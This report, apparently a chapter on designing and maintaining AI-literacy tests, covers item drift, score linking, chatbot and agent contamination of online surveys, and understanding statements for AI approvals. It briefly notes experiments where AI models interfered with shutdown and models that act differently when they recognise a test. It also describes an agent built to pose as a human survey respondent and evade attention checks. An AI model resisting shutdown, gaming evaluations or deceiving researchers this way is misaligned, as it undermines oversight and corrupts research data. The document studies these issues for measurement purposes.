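The Navy study also removed two items on "weak" and "strong" AI. The definition behind them did not match how people have used the terms, and on one of the items trainees did worse after their course than before it. The philosopher John Searle introduced the distinction in 1980, using "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Many people now use the term for AI with human-level general abilities, so people who learned different meanings may choose different answers.

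The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted in a similar way between the two definitions in the first section. One of Amodei and colleagues' examples in 2016 was a cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but keep a lost phone. The owner can easily tell the two apart but has no time to inspect every object. With the systems Bowman and colleagues had in mind in 2022, a person with unlimited time might still be unable to tell whether the work is right. Suppose an item asks what makes oversight difficult, and the options include "People lack the time to check everything" and "People cannot judge the work". The best answer in 2016 was the lack of time, but a reader of the 2022 paper would choose the inability to judge, so the shift can make the original answer key wrong.

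The word "alignment" has gained a second meaning, which can give a test item two correct answers. In 2018, Paul Christiano defined an aligned system as one that tries to do what its operator wants. In 2022, OpenAI described training language models on human feedback as a way of aligning them with users' intentions. As chatbots spread, people began to use "alignment" for this training in general, including the part that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Suppose an item asks whether a chatbot is aligned if it refuses to help a user write a scam email. Under the 2018 definition, with the user as operator, it is not, because it isn't trying to do what the user wants. In the newer sense it is, because alignment training is supposed to produce such refusals. Well-informed people will split between the two answers, and the item will no longer distinguish them from everyone else.

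For both terms, the safest fix is to describe the situation without using the word, or else to give the author and year of the definition.

### Looking after the items

Maintenance starts with a record for every item that gives the date of the key, the key's source and the date of the next review. Noting what would make the key wrong also helps, because a reviewer can then search for that.

*Illustration only: invented records for three items*

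| Item | Key, as of December 2026 | Source | What would change it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice question | (b) | Published statements of the instrumental convergence thesis | The argument itself takes a different form | December 2027 |
| "In some experiments, AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down" | True | The shutdown experiments | The researchers retract the results | June 2027 |
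| A named chatbot cannot remember earlier conversations | True | The company's manual | A new version | March 2027 |

The chatbot item is probably not worth keeping. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026) notes that what AI does well and badly changes with each release, and that findings about specific tools may be obsolete before they are published. Arieli-Attali and colleagues recommend testing fundamentals that change slowly, such as what follows from training on huge amounts of text. A test writer who wants to cover chatbot memory could ask what a person should find out before telling a chatbot something private. The correct answer would stay the same whether or not the next version remembers conversations.

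The next step is regular expert review. Every six months, a few specialists could answer all the items without seeing the key, as the original panel did. The test maker should also add a review after a major product release, a retraction or a widely reported incident. The board in charge of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests US schoolchildren, reviews its test plans at least once every ten years. AIR's *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a 2018 mathematics review that led to a new plan for 2026. That schedule can work for mathematics, but an AI safety test plan written in 2018 would have come before ChatGPT and AI agents.

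Experts can't tell whether an item has become easier for the public, so the test maker also has to monitor the answers. The method the previous section used to compare optimists with pessimists can also compare people who took the test in different years. If people in 2028 get an item right more often than people in 2026 who had the same score on the other items, the item has probably drifted.

When answers arrive continuously, a running total can detect slow changes. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) suggests a cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart. Suppose 300 people a month answer an item, and their scores on the other items imply that 50% should get it right. Over four successive months, the actual figures are 54%, 55%, 54% and 55%. Chance could explain any one of these results, since the 95% margin is about 5.7 points. The chart subtracts a small allowance,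 here 1.5 points, from each month's excess over 50% and adds up what remains, giving running totals of 2.5, 6.0, 8.5 and 12.0. An alarm set at 10 would go off in the fourth month.

*Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* gives a rule for items whose difficulty changes. If an item's difficulty moves moderately in the same direction in two successive sets of tests, the examiners replace it with the average of the two values. If it changes a lot, they remove the item immediately. Averaging makes sense for gradual drift, but not when the answer key is out of date, because the average of a value from before the change and one from after it describes neither period. A safety test should retire an item as soon as its key becomes outdated, and keep the old answers with a note of the date.

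*When the Target Domain Changes* (2026), a paper on English tests, uses the term "construct drift" for a gap that opens between what scores are supposed to mean and what people need to do in real life. The statistics used to monitor a test can all look healthy while this happens. A 2023 safety test that covered only chatbots, for example, could have stable items and still fail to measure whether people know what an AI agent should be allowed to do. Reviewers therefore need to reread the test's blueprint as well as its items and ask what is missing.

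### Linking one version to the next

Once some items have changed, a score of 14 on the new version may not mean the same as 14 on the old one. Anchor items, which stay the same in both versions, make it possible to compare them. The test maker fits the IRT model separately to each year's answers, so zero on each scale is that year's average person. If people have become more knowledgeable, the anchors will look easier on the new scale. A linear formula converts the old difficulties to the new scale:

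b_new = A × b_old + B

A is often the standard deviation of the anchors' new difficulties divided by that of their old difficulties. B is then the mean of the new difficulties minus A times the mean of the old ones. Weber and colleagues compared this method with four others in simulations and found that the choice made little difference.

*Illustration only: invented difficulties for five anchors*

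| | 2026 | 2028, all anchors stable | 2028, anchor 5 has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Anchor 2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Anchor 3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anchor 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Anchor 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Mean | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| SD | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| A | | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| B | | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Apparent rise in average knowledge | | 0.25 | 0.79 |

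If all the anchors are stable, A is 0.8 and B is −0.2. An item with a difficulty of 1.5 on the 2026 scale would have a difficulty of 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.0 on the 2028 scale. To find out how much people have learned, the test maker uses the formula in reverse. The average person in 2028 is at 0 on the 2028 scale, which corresponds to (0 + 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.25 on the 2026 scale, so average knowledge has risen by a quarter of a standard deviation.

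Now suppose anchor 5 asks what an AI "agent" is. The question was hard in 2026, but by 2028 advertisements have explained the word to everybody. The item's wording is unchanged, but it now measures exposure to advertising. The formula is valid only if an anchor is equally hard for equally knowledgeable people in both years. Here it counts the drop in difficulty as learning and gives a rise of 0.79, more than three times the real one. If the item had become harder instead, the formula would have hidden the real progress or even shown a decline. Recalculating with only the other four anchors brings the rise back to 0.25.

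Smaller changes do less damage. In *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift*, Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil (2026) simulated a 40-item test with eight anchors and made one or two of the anchors harder by 0.25 or 0.5. With a linking method that is less sensitive to a single odd anchor, this made the results more variable but hardly biased them. The change in the invented example is three times the largest one they simulated. A single popular product could also make several safety anchors easier at once, and then no single anchor would look unusual.

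Anchor items do change in difficulty on real tests. Park, Lee and Xing (2016), in *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models*, followed 21 mathematics anchors that American eighth graders answered in 1999, 2003 and 2007 as part of TIMSS, an international school test. Between 1999 and 2007, an item's difficulty shifted by 0.51 on average, up or down, and the items became 0.34 easier overall. More than half of that overall shift came from a single item, whose difficulty fell by 4.00. The other 20 items became only 0.15 easier overall. According to the published values, an average student's chance of getting the single item right was about 32% in 2003 and 92% in 2007. Four years of teaching are unlikely to have caused such a large change in one item alone, so an error in the data or a change to the item seems more plausible.

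A common rule is that anchors should make up at least 20% of a test. A 20-item safety test would then have four, which is too few if one turns out to be bad. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* notes that the rule was meant for large collections of items. Weber and colleagues cite a study in which sets of ten or more anchors worked well but a set of five did not. In their own simulations, anchors worked better when they discriminated well and were hard to guess, and samples of fewer than 100 people were inadequate. The Navy researchers kept 13 of their old items, which would have been enough anchors, but they had only 13 trainees in each group.

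### Comparable trends or current content

If half of a 20-item test has to stay the same, only ten items can be updated as AI changes. Keeping all 20 items the same would make scores easiest to compare over time, but after a few years the test would measure knowledge that no longer matters much.

Small changes to a school test can break a trend. In 1986, the NAEP reading results for 9- and 17-year-olds fell so sharply that officials delayed publishing them. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that officials tested students again in 1988 and concluded that most of the decline was probably not real. The 1986 test had used questions from 1984 in a different context. The official report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." In a safety test, the anchors should therefore keep their position as well as their wording, because an item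 about shutdown will be easier if it comes after three new ones about AI agents.

NAEP's solution was to run two assessments. According to NCES, the US agency for education statistics, the long-term trend assessment has remained relatively unchanged since 1990, while the main assessment changes about every decade to keep up with what schools teach. Results from the two can't be compared directly. The main assessment starts a new trend when its content changes too much, as it did for science in 2009. Before deciding whether to start a new trend, officials can run a bridge study to check whether the old and new versions are similar enough to share a scale. AIR recommends smaller and more frequent changes, which would keep comparisons sound over perhaps a decade, but not over 20 or 30 years.

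Few organizations could afford two national assessments of AI safety, but one test can combine a fixed part with a current one. Ten anchor items on principles, such as the invoice question and the question about what 5,000 clean test runs prove, would come first, always in the same order. Ten current items would follow, and the test maker would replace them as they expire. The test maker would report the trend from the anchors alone and use all 20 items to describe what people know that year. The trend would leave out much of what is new, and the test maker should say so next to the graph.

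When the blueprint changes, for example to give AI agents their own group of questions, a bridge study would be worth running. The test maker would randomly give half the sample the old version and half the new one in the same month. The two halves should be equally knowledgeable, so any difference in their average scores beyond chance comes from the versions. To also compare how the versions rank people, the test maker would need some people to take both, in random order. If the new version turns out to measure something different, starting a new line on the graph is more honest than adjusting the scores until the two lines meet.

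## Online tests when respondents can look up answers or ask a chatbot

Most surveys of AI knowledge are taken online and unsupervised, so a respondent who answers correctly may have looked the answer up. Political scientists have studied this problem for more than a decade. DeBell's *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys* reports that in the 2016 American National Election Study, 23% of people interviewed face to face correctly said that US senators serve six-year terms, compared with 45% of people who answered online. Different kinds of people may have agreed to each version, but experiments that assigned the version at random also found higher scores online.

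### How often people look up answers

The simplest way to find out whether respondents got help is to ask them. Clifford and Jerit did this with ten samples in *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys* (2016), asking people whether they had used the internet or another person. Between 24% and 41% of students said yes, compared with 14% of a national YouGov sample and 4% to 7% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website for small paid tasks. The researchers suggest that the rates differ because students want to feel knowledgeable, while MTurk workers lose money if they spend time searching.

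Some people who look up answers deny it. DeBell detected lookups with a "catch question", which is so obscure that anyone who gets it right has almost certainly searched. One was the year in which the US Supreme Court decided Geer v. Connecticut, and 18% of people who had received no instructions typed the correct year. In another of DeBell's studies, 75% of the people who had looked up an answer admitted it, but only 56% admitted it when they had been asked not to look.

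Tracking software gives the most direct evidence of how often respondents look up answers. In *Who's cheating on your survey?* (2022), Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues recorded the web pages that members of a German panel visited during four surveys in 2017. They found that 23% looked up at least one answer, but never more than 12% on any single item. People who felt politically competent but knew little were more likely to search. For *The Myth of Cheating on Self-Completed Surveys* (2012), YouGov downloaded the browser histories of 505 people after each interview and found only two lookups. People may search less when a researcher is nearby.

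### Requests, promises and time limits

Clifford and Jerit randomly gave 845 students one of four introductions to eight political questions.

| Introduction | Admitted looking up answers | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41% | 5.1 |
| Request not to search, worded sympathetically | 22% | 4.5 |
| Request, plus a limit of 30 seconds per question | 16% | 4.3 |
| Request, plus a yes-or-no promise | 10% | 4.4 |

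Clifford and Jerit recommend the promise, which produced the fewest admissions of looking up answers. But scores fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so part of the difference in admissions may be that people who had promised were less willing to confess.

DeBell's catch questions avoid that problem. Asking respondents not to search cut correct answers to the Geer question from 18% to 6%, and adding a promise cut them to 2%. The promise made no difference on a second catch question, and a repeat of the experiment found no clear benefit from it either. Correct answers to the second question were lowest, at 3%, when the request and promise were combined with a reminder to anyone who had just answered a catch question correctly. DeBell's request also warned people that some questions would reveal lookups, which may be why it worked so well.

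Time limits are a poor way to stop respondents from looking up answers to AI safety questions. The median student who admitted searching took only 27 seconds per question. The revised invoice question has 81 words, which take about 20 seconds to read at a normal speed, so a limit short enough to prevent a search would leave slow readers no time to think.

A safety test could easily include a catch question, which hardly anyone can answer from memory but a search would resolve. For example, it could ask people to type how many US adults took the Allen Institute's 2021 quiz (1,547). Correct answers would suggest that some people were looking things up, but they couldn't be used to estimate the lookup rate for the whole test, since Munzert and colleagues found that rates varied from about 1% to 8% between types of question.

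### People who use chatbots

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three situations that people often confuse. A person may use a chatbot for some answers, an AI agent may complete a survey after a person gives it the link, or agents may hold their own accounts on a survey panel with no human involved.

There is plenty of evidence that people use chatbots to answer surveys. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform said they had used language models for open-ended survey questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of AI use in their summer 2025 survey about drones and privacy. They flagged people who copied the survey's text and also pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open-ended answer,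 or who admitted using AI. They flagged 41 of 49 people on MTurk (84%) but only four of 50 (8%) on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. Because the sample was small, the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

Some higher figures are less reliable than they look. Nature's *Will AI ruin the social sciences — or revolutionize them?* (2026) reports an estimate that up to 45% of responses to one team's surveys are copied from language models. The figure seems to come from *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), which reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted anything on one page. Some of them may only have been moving their own text.

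People who use chatbots during a test don't necessarily score well. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of the people flagged for suspected chatbot use passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. Three leading chatbots all answered that question correctly. The researchers suspect that some people had a chatbot write the long answers and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

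### Agents that complete whole surveys

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building an agent that completes surveys as an invented person with a fixed age, income and education. It types with plausible mistakes and pauses as if reading. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials, 300 on each of 20 standard attention checks. Westwood also gave it tasks that are too hard for most people, such as writing code in the programming language FORTRAN, so that completing them would expose an AI system. The agent declined 97.7% of these. A hard catch question may therefore miss an agent instructed to imitate human limits.

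Such an agent would not always get a near-perfect score on a knowledge test. When Westwood asked the agent for the capitals of US states, it got 96% right when playing a person with a postgraduate degree and 30% right when playing a person who had not finished high school. In a survey of AI knowledge, agents like this could create or exaggerate a link between education and understanding.

Ordinary commercial agents were easier to stop. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran agents from three companies 90 times each on versions of their survey. Google's Gemini always refused. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 runs of the basic version, but none of the 30 runs of a version whose first page asked respondents not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed 21 runs of the basic version and seven of the other. When the survey asked about AI use, the agents disclosed it in nearly every completed run.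 Xu and Malkin caution that users could tell an agent to lie, and newer agents may behave differently.

Few AI agents seem to have been taking surveys in early 2026, even though attention checks no longer prove that a respondent is human. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, which had made no mistakes on 249 trial surveys. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector. Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom have ties to Prolific, reply that Westwood never showed that an agent could join a panel and keep its account. Both objections seem fair.

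### How chatbots do on literacy tests

No published study seems to report how language models score on GLAT, AICOS or the Hornberger test. The closest precedent is *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), which asked several OpenAI models 21 multiple-choice questions about personal finance, 20 times each. Guessing would have scored 33%. Models based on GPT-3.5 scored about 65%, and GPT-4 scored 99%. Today's models would probably do about as well on most AI literacy items.

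A test maker could put the questions to several chatbots in an afternoon. If several of them agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong or out of date. A respondent who repeats several unusual mistakes that all the chatbots make may have used a chatbot.

### What contamination does to the results

Suppose 15% of respondents submit chatbot answers that are 99% correct, and the rest average 55%. The observed average is

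0.15 × 99 + 0.85 × 55 = 61.6

or about 62%. The same calculation works for single items and for differences between groups.

*Illustration only: invented figures, with chatbot answers 99% correct on every item*

| | Nobody uses a chatbot | 15% submit chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55% | 62% |
| Easy item | 80% | 83% |
| Hard item | 20% | 32% |
| Item on a strong misunderstanding | 10% | 23% |
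| Gap between groups that average 50% and 60% | 10 points | 8.5 points |

Results on hard items change most because more people had them wrong. For the item on a strong misunderstanding, a result of 10% correct is a clear sign that a wrong option attracts people. At 23%, the result looks as if everyone had guessed, and the test maker may not notice the misunderstanding.

Chatbot answers shrink real gaps between groups when they are equally common in each group, and can create false gaps when they are more common in one. If 25% of younger people and 5% of older people submit chatbot answers, and both groups would average 55% unaided, the younger group will average 66% and the older group 57%. Chatbot answers can also distort trends. If their share rises from 5% to 20% between two surveys, the average will rise by 6.6 points although nobody has learned anything.

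Subtracting seven points from every average would not fix this. If the 15% had instead clicked at random, as some of Xu and Malkin's participants may have done, the average would be about 51%. Without knowing what those people did, a researcher can't tell whether 55% is too high or too low. Chatbot use by a group of respondents, like careless answering, can make a test look more reliable than it is.

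Looking up answers may have less effect on how knowledge relates to other variables. Munzert and colleagues compared results before and after marking looked-up answers as wrong, and found no substantial change in how knowledge related to age, education or political interest. This may not hold for chatbots, because searches affected only a few answers per person, while a chatbot can answer an entire test.

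### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request, promise and catch question | Reduce searching at almost no cost | People and agents can ignore it |
| Process data, such as pasting and time away from the page | Flag copied text in written answers | It misses a phone next to the computer |
| Supervised sample | Measure what people know without help | It costs more |
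| Oral explanation of a few answers | Show whether a person can defend an answer | It takes an examiner's time and favors fluent speakers |
| Declared open-book test | Give everyone the same help | It measures the person and the tool together |

Process data works best for written answers, because a person answering a multiple-choice question has nothing to paste. Other signs of lookups are unreliable. In the German panel, 66% of people visited other websites during at least one survey, but only about a third of them were looking up answers. When Munzert and colleagues tried to predict lookups from response times and other details, four in ten of the cases they flagged were honest, and they missed four in ten of the real lookups. Blocking copy and paste can make answers worse. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29% of people gave useless replies, such as "yes" to a question that called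 for an explanation.

For a large survey, supervising a random subsample may be the best value. The test maker could randomly assign, say, 300 of 3,000 people to take the test on a video call and have the rest take it alone. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between the two averages will have a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points, small enough to detect the seven-point rise in the illustration. The comparison would be fair only if few people dropped out after learning that someone would watch. AICOS could benefit from such a check, since its participants came from Prolific. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* describes excluding 32 people with attention checks, but those checks would not have caught a careful person using a chatbot.

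An open-book test needs different questions from a closed-book one. If a chatbot can answer every item, the scores will mostly reflect who used it. A better task would give every respondent the same chatbot, a company's rules and a proposed list of permissions for an AI agent that handles invoices, and ask what should change. The test maker should also have the chatbot do the task alone. If people using the chatbot do no better than the chatbot by itself, their scores are weak evidence of what they understand.

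### Should understanding include the use of AI?

People outside a test can usually ask a chatbot, so an unaided score may underestimate how well they would cope. DeBell accepts that looking things up is a valuable civic skill. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* goes further, asking when AI help should count as a normal part of how people answer. That depends on whether a study is about the person alone or the person with the tool. Bogart and colleagues argue that tests for workers should measure practical use of AI. In their small Navy study, scenario questions tracked performance on other practical tasks better than general AI literacy tests did. One scenario was about what happens when engineers' vague repair reports are used to check an AI system that predicts landing gear failures. A chatbot could probably answer that question too, so the result supports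 using practical questions but not allowing outside help.

The case for testing people without help is that they need some knowledge to use help well. Jin and colleagues found a link between GLAT scores and work with a chatbot, which suggests this is true. Someone who has never heard that an agent can pursue the wrong goal has no reason to ask a chatbot about it. People also mistake what they can find for what they know. Clifford and Jerit cite experiments in which people rated themselves as more knowledgeable after searching for answers to trivia questions.

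With AI safety, unlike political knowledge, the source of help may be the system a person is supposed to check. Someone who asks an agent whether its own permissions are safe has no independent way to judge the reply. An agent may also act too fast for its supervisor to consult anything. So a safety test should measure unaided understanding first. If a job involves working with AI, the test maker can add an open-book task but should report its score separately. When a survey neither forbids nor provides help, some people answer alone and others use a chatbot, and the test maker can't tell who did which.

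## Testing policymakers and people who approve AI systems

No published study seems to report how legislators or their staff score on a test of AI knowledge. Surveys of them mostly measure how much they use AI or what they want done about it, rather than how well they understand it.

### What surveys of officials have measured

Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on the largest recent survey, in which the consultancy Penta Group asked 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff about their use of AI. Six in ten use AI at least once a day, and 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. But a trainer from the POPVOX Foundation, whose account the think tank AEI published, found that some congressional staff are very comfortable with AI while others have never used it.

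Two surveys of state legislators mainly measured opinions. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and answered by 129 offices in 44 states. Of these, 65% wanted to start regulating AI at once, and 96% supported its careful management, a goal that is hard to oppose. The survey, which predates ChatGPT, also asked about prior knowledge of AI, but its main findings concern attitudes. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* covers an anonymous poll from March 2026 with six questions and 40 respondents. Most used AI in their work, and 38% were undecided about whether the government should use it more. The poll can't distinguish legislators who are undecided after studying the question from those who know nothing about it.

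The closest thing to a measure of what members of Congress know about AI is a set of self-ratings from 2023. In Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*, Senator Cynthia Lummis rated her understanding of AI at 1.5 out of 10 and Representative Nancy Mace rated hers at "eight or nine". Representative Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, chose five, possibly because he had a better idea of how much there is to know.

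Other public employees do take a scored test. *2025/2026 Artificial Intelligence Training Program*, from TMLIRP, a risk pool for Texas local governments, has ten multiple-choice questions for the kind of yearly course that the Texas Legislature requires some employees and officials to take. The test is easy to pass without knowing anything about AI. The correct answer to six of the ten questions is C, so an employee who circled C every time would score 60%. The answer to the question on accuracy can be guessed from the wording, because the correct option contains "may" and two of the wrong ones contain "always" and "automatically". The form also has spaces for an "original" and a "corrected" score, so employees can apparently fix their mistakes, and the final score may only show that they finished the course. The question closest to loss of control is about what to do when AI use starts to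 have negative effects, and the correct answer is to stop using it.

### Why ordinary tests suit legislators badly

There are too few legislators to try out test items in the usual way. Fitting a two-parameter item response model normally requires about 500 people, and the US Congress has only 535 voting members. A test maker could try out the items on congressional staff instead, but would then have to assume that the items work the same way for members.

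Many legislators would also refuse to take part. About 98% of those invited to Jacobson and colleagues' survey did not answer, and the 129 offices that did may have been unusually interested in AI. The 65% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points if those offices were a random sample, but the actual error could be larger. Refusals would probably distort a knowledge test more, since members who expect to do badly have the most reason to stay away.

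A low score could also end up in an opponent's campaign advertisement. In such small groups, anonymity offers less protection than it seems to. In the Ohio poll, 73% of Democrats wanted federal regulation of AI, 7% wanted state regulation and 20% were undecided. If all 40 respondents belonged to one of the two parties and answered this question, the published percentages are only possible with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% is one person. Test scores broken down by party and committee could expose individuals in the same way.

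One solution is to give each member a different five of the test's 20 items. Nobody then has a full score that could leak, and the test takes a quarter of the time. But with 40 members, each item gets only about ten answers, so even the group average would be rough.

It may also be unclear who answered the questions. Jacobson and colleagues count participating "offices", and Penta Group's figures combine policymakers with senior staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes congressional staff who write with chatbots and Senator Tommy Tuberville, who asks ChatGPT about Medicare. An aide or a chatbot could easily complete a test sent to a member. Testing aides is reasonable if they do most of the work on AI bills, but the test maker should report the results as the aides'.

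### Knowing a concept or knowing whom to trust

Legislators can't become experts in every subject they vote on. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) describes members of Congress who rely on staff, visiting fellows and company briefings. But many of the people who know most about AI work for companies with a financial interest in the rules. Congress used to get advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. According to Transformer, training programs now aim to teach officials enough to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust.

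Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it is to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while both parties, on average, ranked academics second on ethical and social issues. The rankings show whom legislators intend to listen to, but not whether they would notice when a source they favor is wrong.

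Officials need fewer technical details than engineers, but they do need the concepts needed to recognize a weak claim. Suppose a company tells a committee that its model passed every safety test. A member who knows that models can behave differently when they recognize a test can ask whether this one did. Without that knowledge, the member can only judge the speaker, perhaps by confidence or reputation.

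An item for legislators could be based on their work, like those Bogart and colleagues wrote for other jobs. This one is about weighing advice:

*A lobbyist for an AI company and a university researcher both tell a committee that the company's new model is safe. Which fact would add most to the evidence?*

- (a) Both of them have advised the committee for years.
- (b) Both of them have studied the company's test results.
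- (c) The researcher ran separate tests, which the model passed.
- (d) The researcher has published many papers on AI models.

The correct answer is (c). Option (b) should attract people who count two opinions based on the same tests as two pieces of evidence.

### The Personal Understanding Statement

A person who approves an AI system has to understand one particular case, which a general test can't cover. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that people can now use AI to produce safety documents that read well but that nobody really understands. Drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, Bloomfield treats understanding as the ability to use an account of something to reason, explain and act, not just recite it. People often believe they have this ability until someone asks them for a step-by-step explanation.

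In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turned this idea into a procedure. The person responsible for a decision writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which argues that they understand the case well enough to decide. The statement covers four objects of understanding:

- the safety justification, meaning the argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy
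- the system in context, meaning what the system is and where it will operate
- the decision in its frame, meaning what the decision is for and what would follow if it were wrong
- the selection of the frame, meaning why this is the right decision to be making

The last object determines whether the others matter. A manager who understands everything about an AI coding agent may still be answering the wrong question if training the existing programmers would have solved the problem.

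For each object, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five capabilities. The table gives one proposed test of each, all for the system in context.

| Capability | Proposed test | Main condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Work out, with the safety file closed, how the system could cause harm | The account matches the file |
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions | The colleague can correctly restate the hazards and controls |
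| Predict | Say how six changes, which an expert has kept secret, would affect the risks | At least five predictions are correct or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in an analysis | The person finds and explains all of them |
| Revise | List the evidence that would reverse the recommendation | Each condition is concrete, measurable and important |

Nobody can check every part of a complex case, so Barrett and colleagues distinguish two ways of relying on it. Decision-makers have direct grasp of a part if they can reconstruct and defend it themselves. Their deference is warranted if they can't do this but know what role the part plays and can give good reasons, beyond their own engineers' approval, to trust the people who produced it.

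The statement also includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If it doesn't, they only need to record the gap. If it does, they must close the gap, defer to someone else and state why, or decline to make the decision.

### One row for an invented decision

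Suppose a county's finance director has to decide whether an AI agent may pay invoices of up to $5,000 without a signature. In a trial, the agent paid 2,000 invoices, none improperly. Software lets it pay only accounts on a list of registered suppliers, and staff check a random 5% of payments. These facts go in the director's row for the safety justification.

*Illustration only: an invented assessment*

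| Capability | Task | The director's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Say what limits the damage if the agent goes wrong | It can pay only registered suppliers, and staff check some payments | Pass, partly by deference |
| Explain | Tell a supplier what could go wrong | The agent might pay the wrong amount, and the checks might miss it | Pass: the supplier can repeat this |
| Predict | The agent makes 20 improper payments in a month. How likely is the check to catch at least one? | "Almost certain" | Fail: the chance is 64% |
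| Challenge | Find the error planted in the file, that the trial proves there will be no improper payments | Zero in 2,000 could still mean up to about 3 in 2,000 | Pass |
| Revise | Say what would reverse the approval | One payment to an account that is not on the list | Pass |

The failed prediction is the most useful result. The check has a 95% chance of missing each improper payment, so the chance of missing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The director records the check in the register as partially understood and important to the decision. Checking 15% of payments would raise the chance of catching at least one improper payment to 96%, so the director can fix the weakness by making that rate a condition of approval.

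The director can't tell whether the software prevents the agent from adding to the list of accounts it can pay. But the county's security engineer, who does not work for the vendor, tried to make the agent add one and failed, which gives the director a reason to defer to the engineer. The director also knows that without the restriction, the agent could pay anybody. The register lists how the model reads scanned invoices as something the director does not understand and does not need to, because the decision depends only on how accurately the model reads them.

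One weakness of the register is that the director judges whether an item matters without understanding it. A director who doesn't know that a model can recognize a test might decide that it doesn't matter whether the trial invoices looked different from real ones. An independent assessor should therefore make that judgment too. An empty register is also hard to interpret. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the register for frame selection lists no gaps, which could reflect good understanding or a brief search.

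Deference can also form a chain. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open how the executive could justify this. If each of the three decisions to defer had an independent 90% chance of being right, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

### What would show that the statement works

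Barrett and colleagues devised 33 tests for a fictional robotics company but did not try them out. The tests cover 19 of the 20 combinations of object and capability, lacking only a "revise" test for the safety justification. Four team members each drafted the material for one object, and the work made them acknowledge gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped write. This suggests that the exercise makes people think, but nobody yet knows whether those who pass the tests understand more than those who fail.

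The first thing to establish is whether different assessors reach the same verdict. Five of the 33 tests rely on self-evaluation, which brings back the problems of self-ratings, and several others rely on a consensus of the project group, whose members may share the same blind spots. Two outside assessors should mark the same recordings separately. Because they would sometimes agree by luck, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

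kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors each pass 80% of the explanations and agree on 80% of them. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance, so kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38. The marking rules would need more work before anyone used the verdicts.

It is harder to test whether writing the statement leads to better decisions. Researchers could give officials invented approval files, some sound and some with a serious hidden flaw, and have a random half write the statement before deciding. They would need about 93 people in each half to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who reject a flawed system. The sound files are essential because without them, officials who reject everything would appear to decide well. The same experiment could show whether people who pass the tests decide better than people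 who fail them. Barrett and colleagues expect prediction to be an especially important capability, and it is also one of the easiest to mark because the expert can compare a written prediction with a known answer.

Even a valid statement would suit some decision-makers better than others. A company or agency can require one from a named manager who is accountable for the result. A legislator casts only one vote among many and has little reason to sign a list of things they do not understand.

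### Scoring explanations of AI bills

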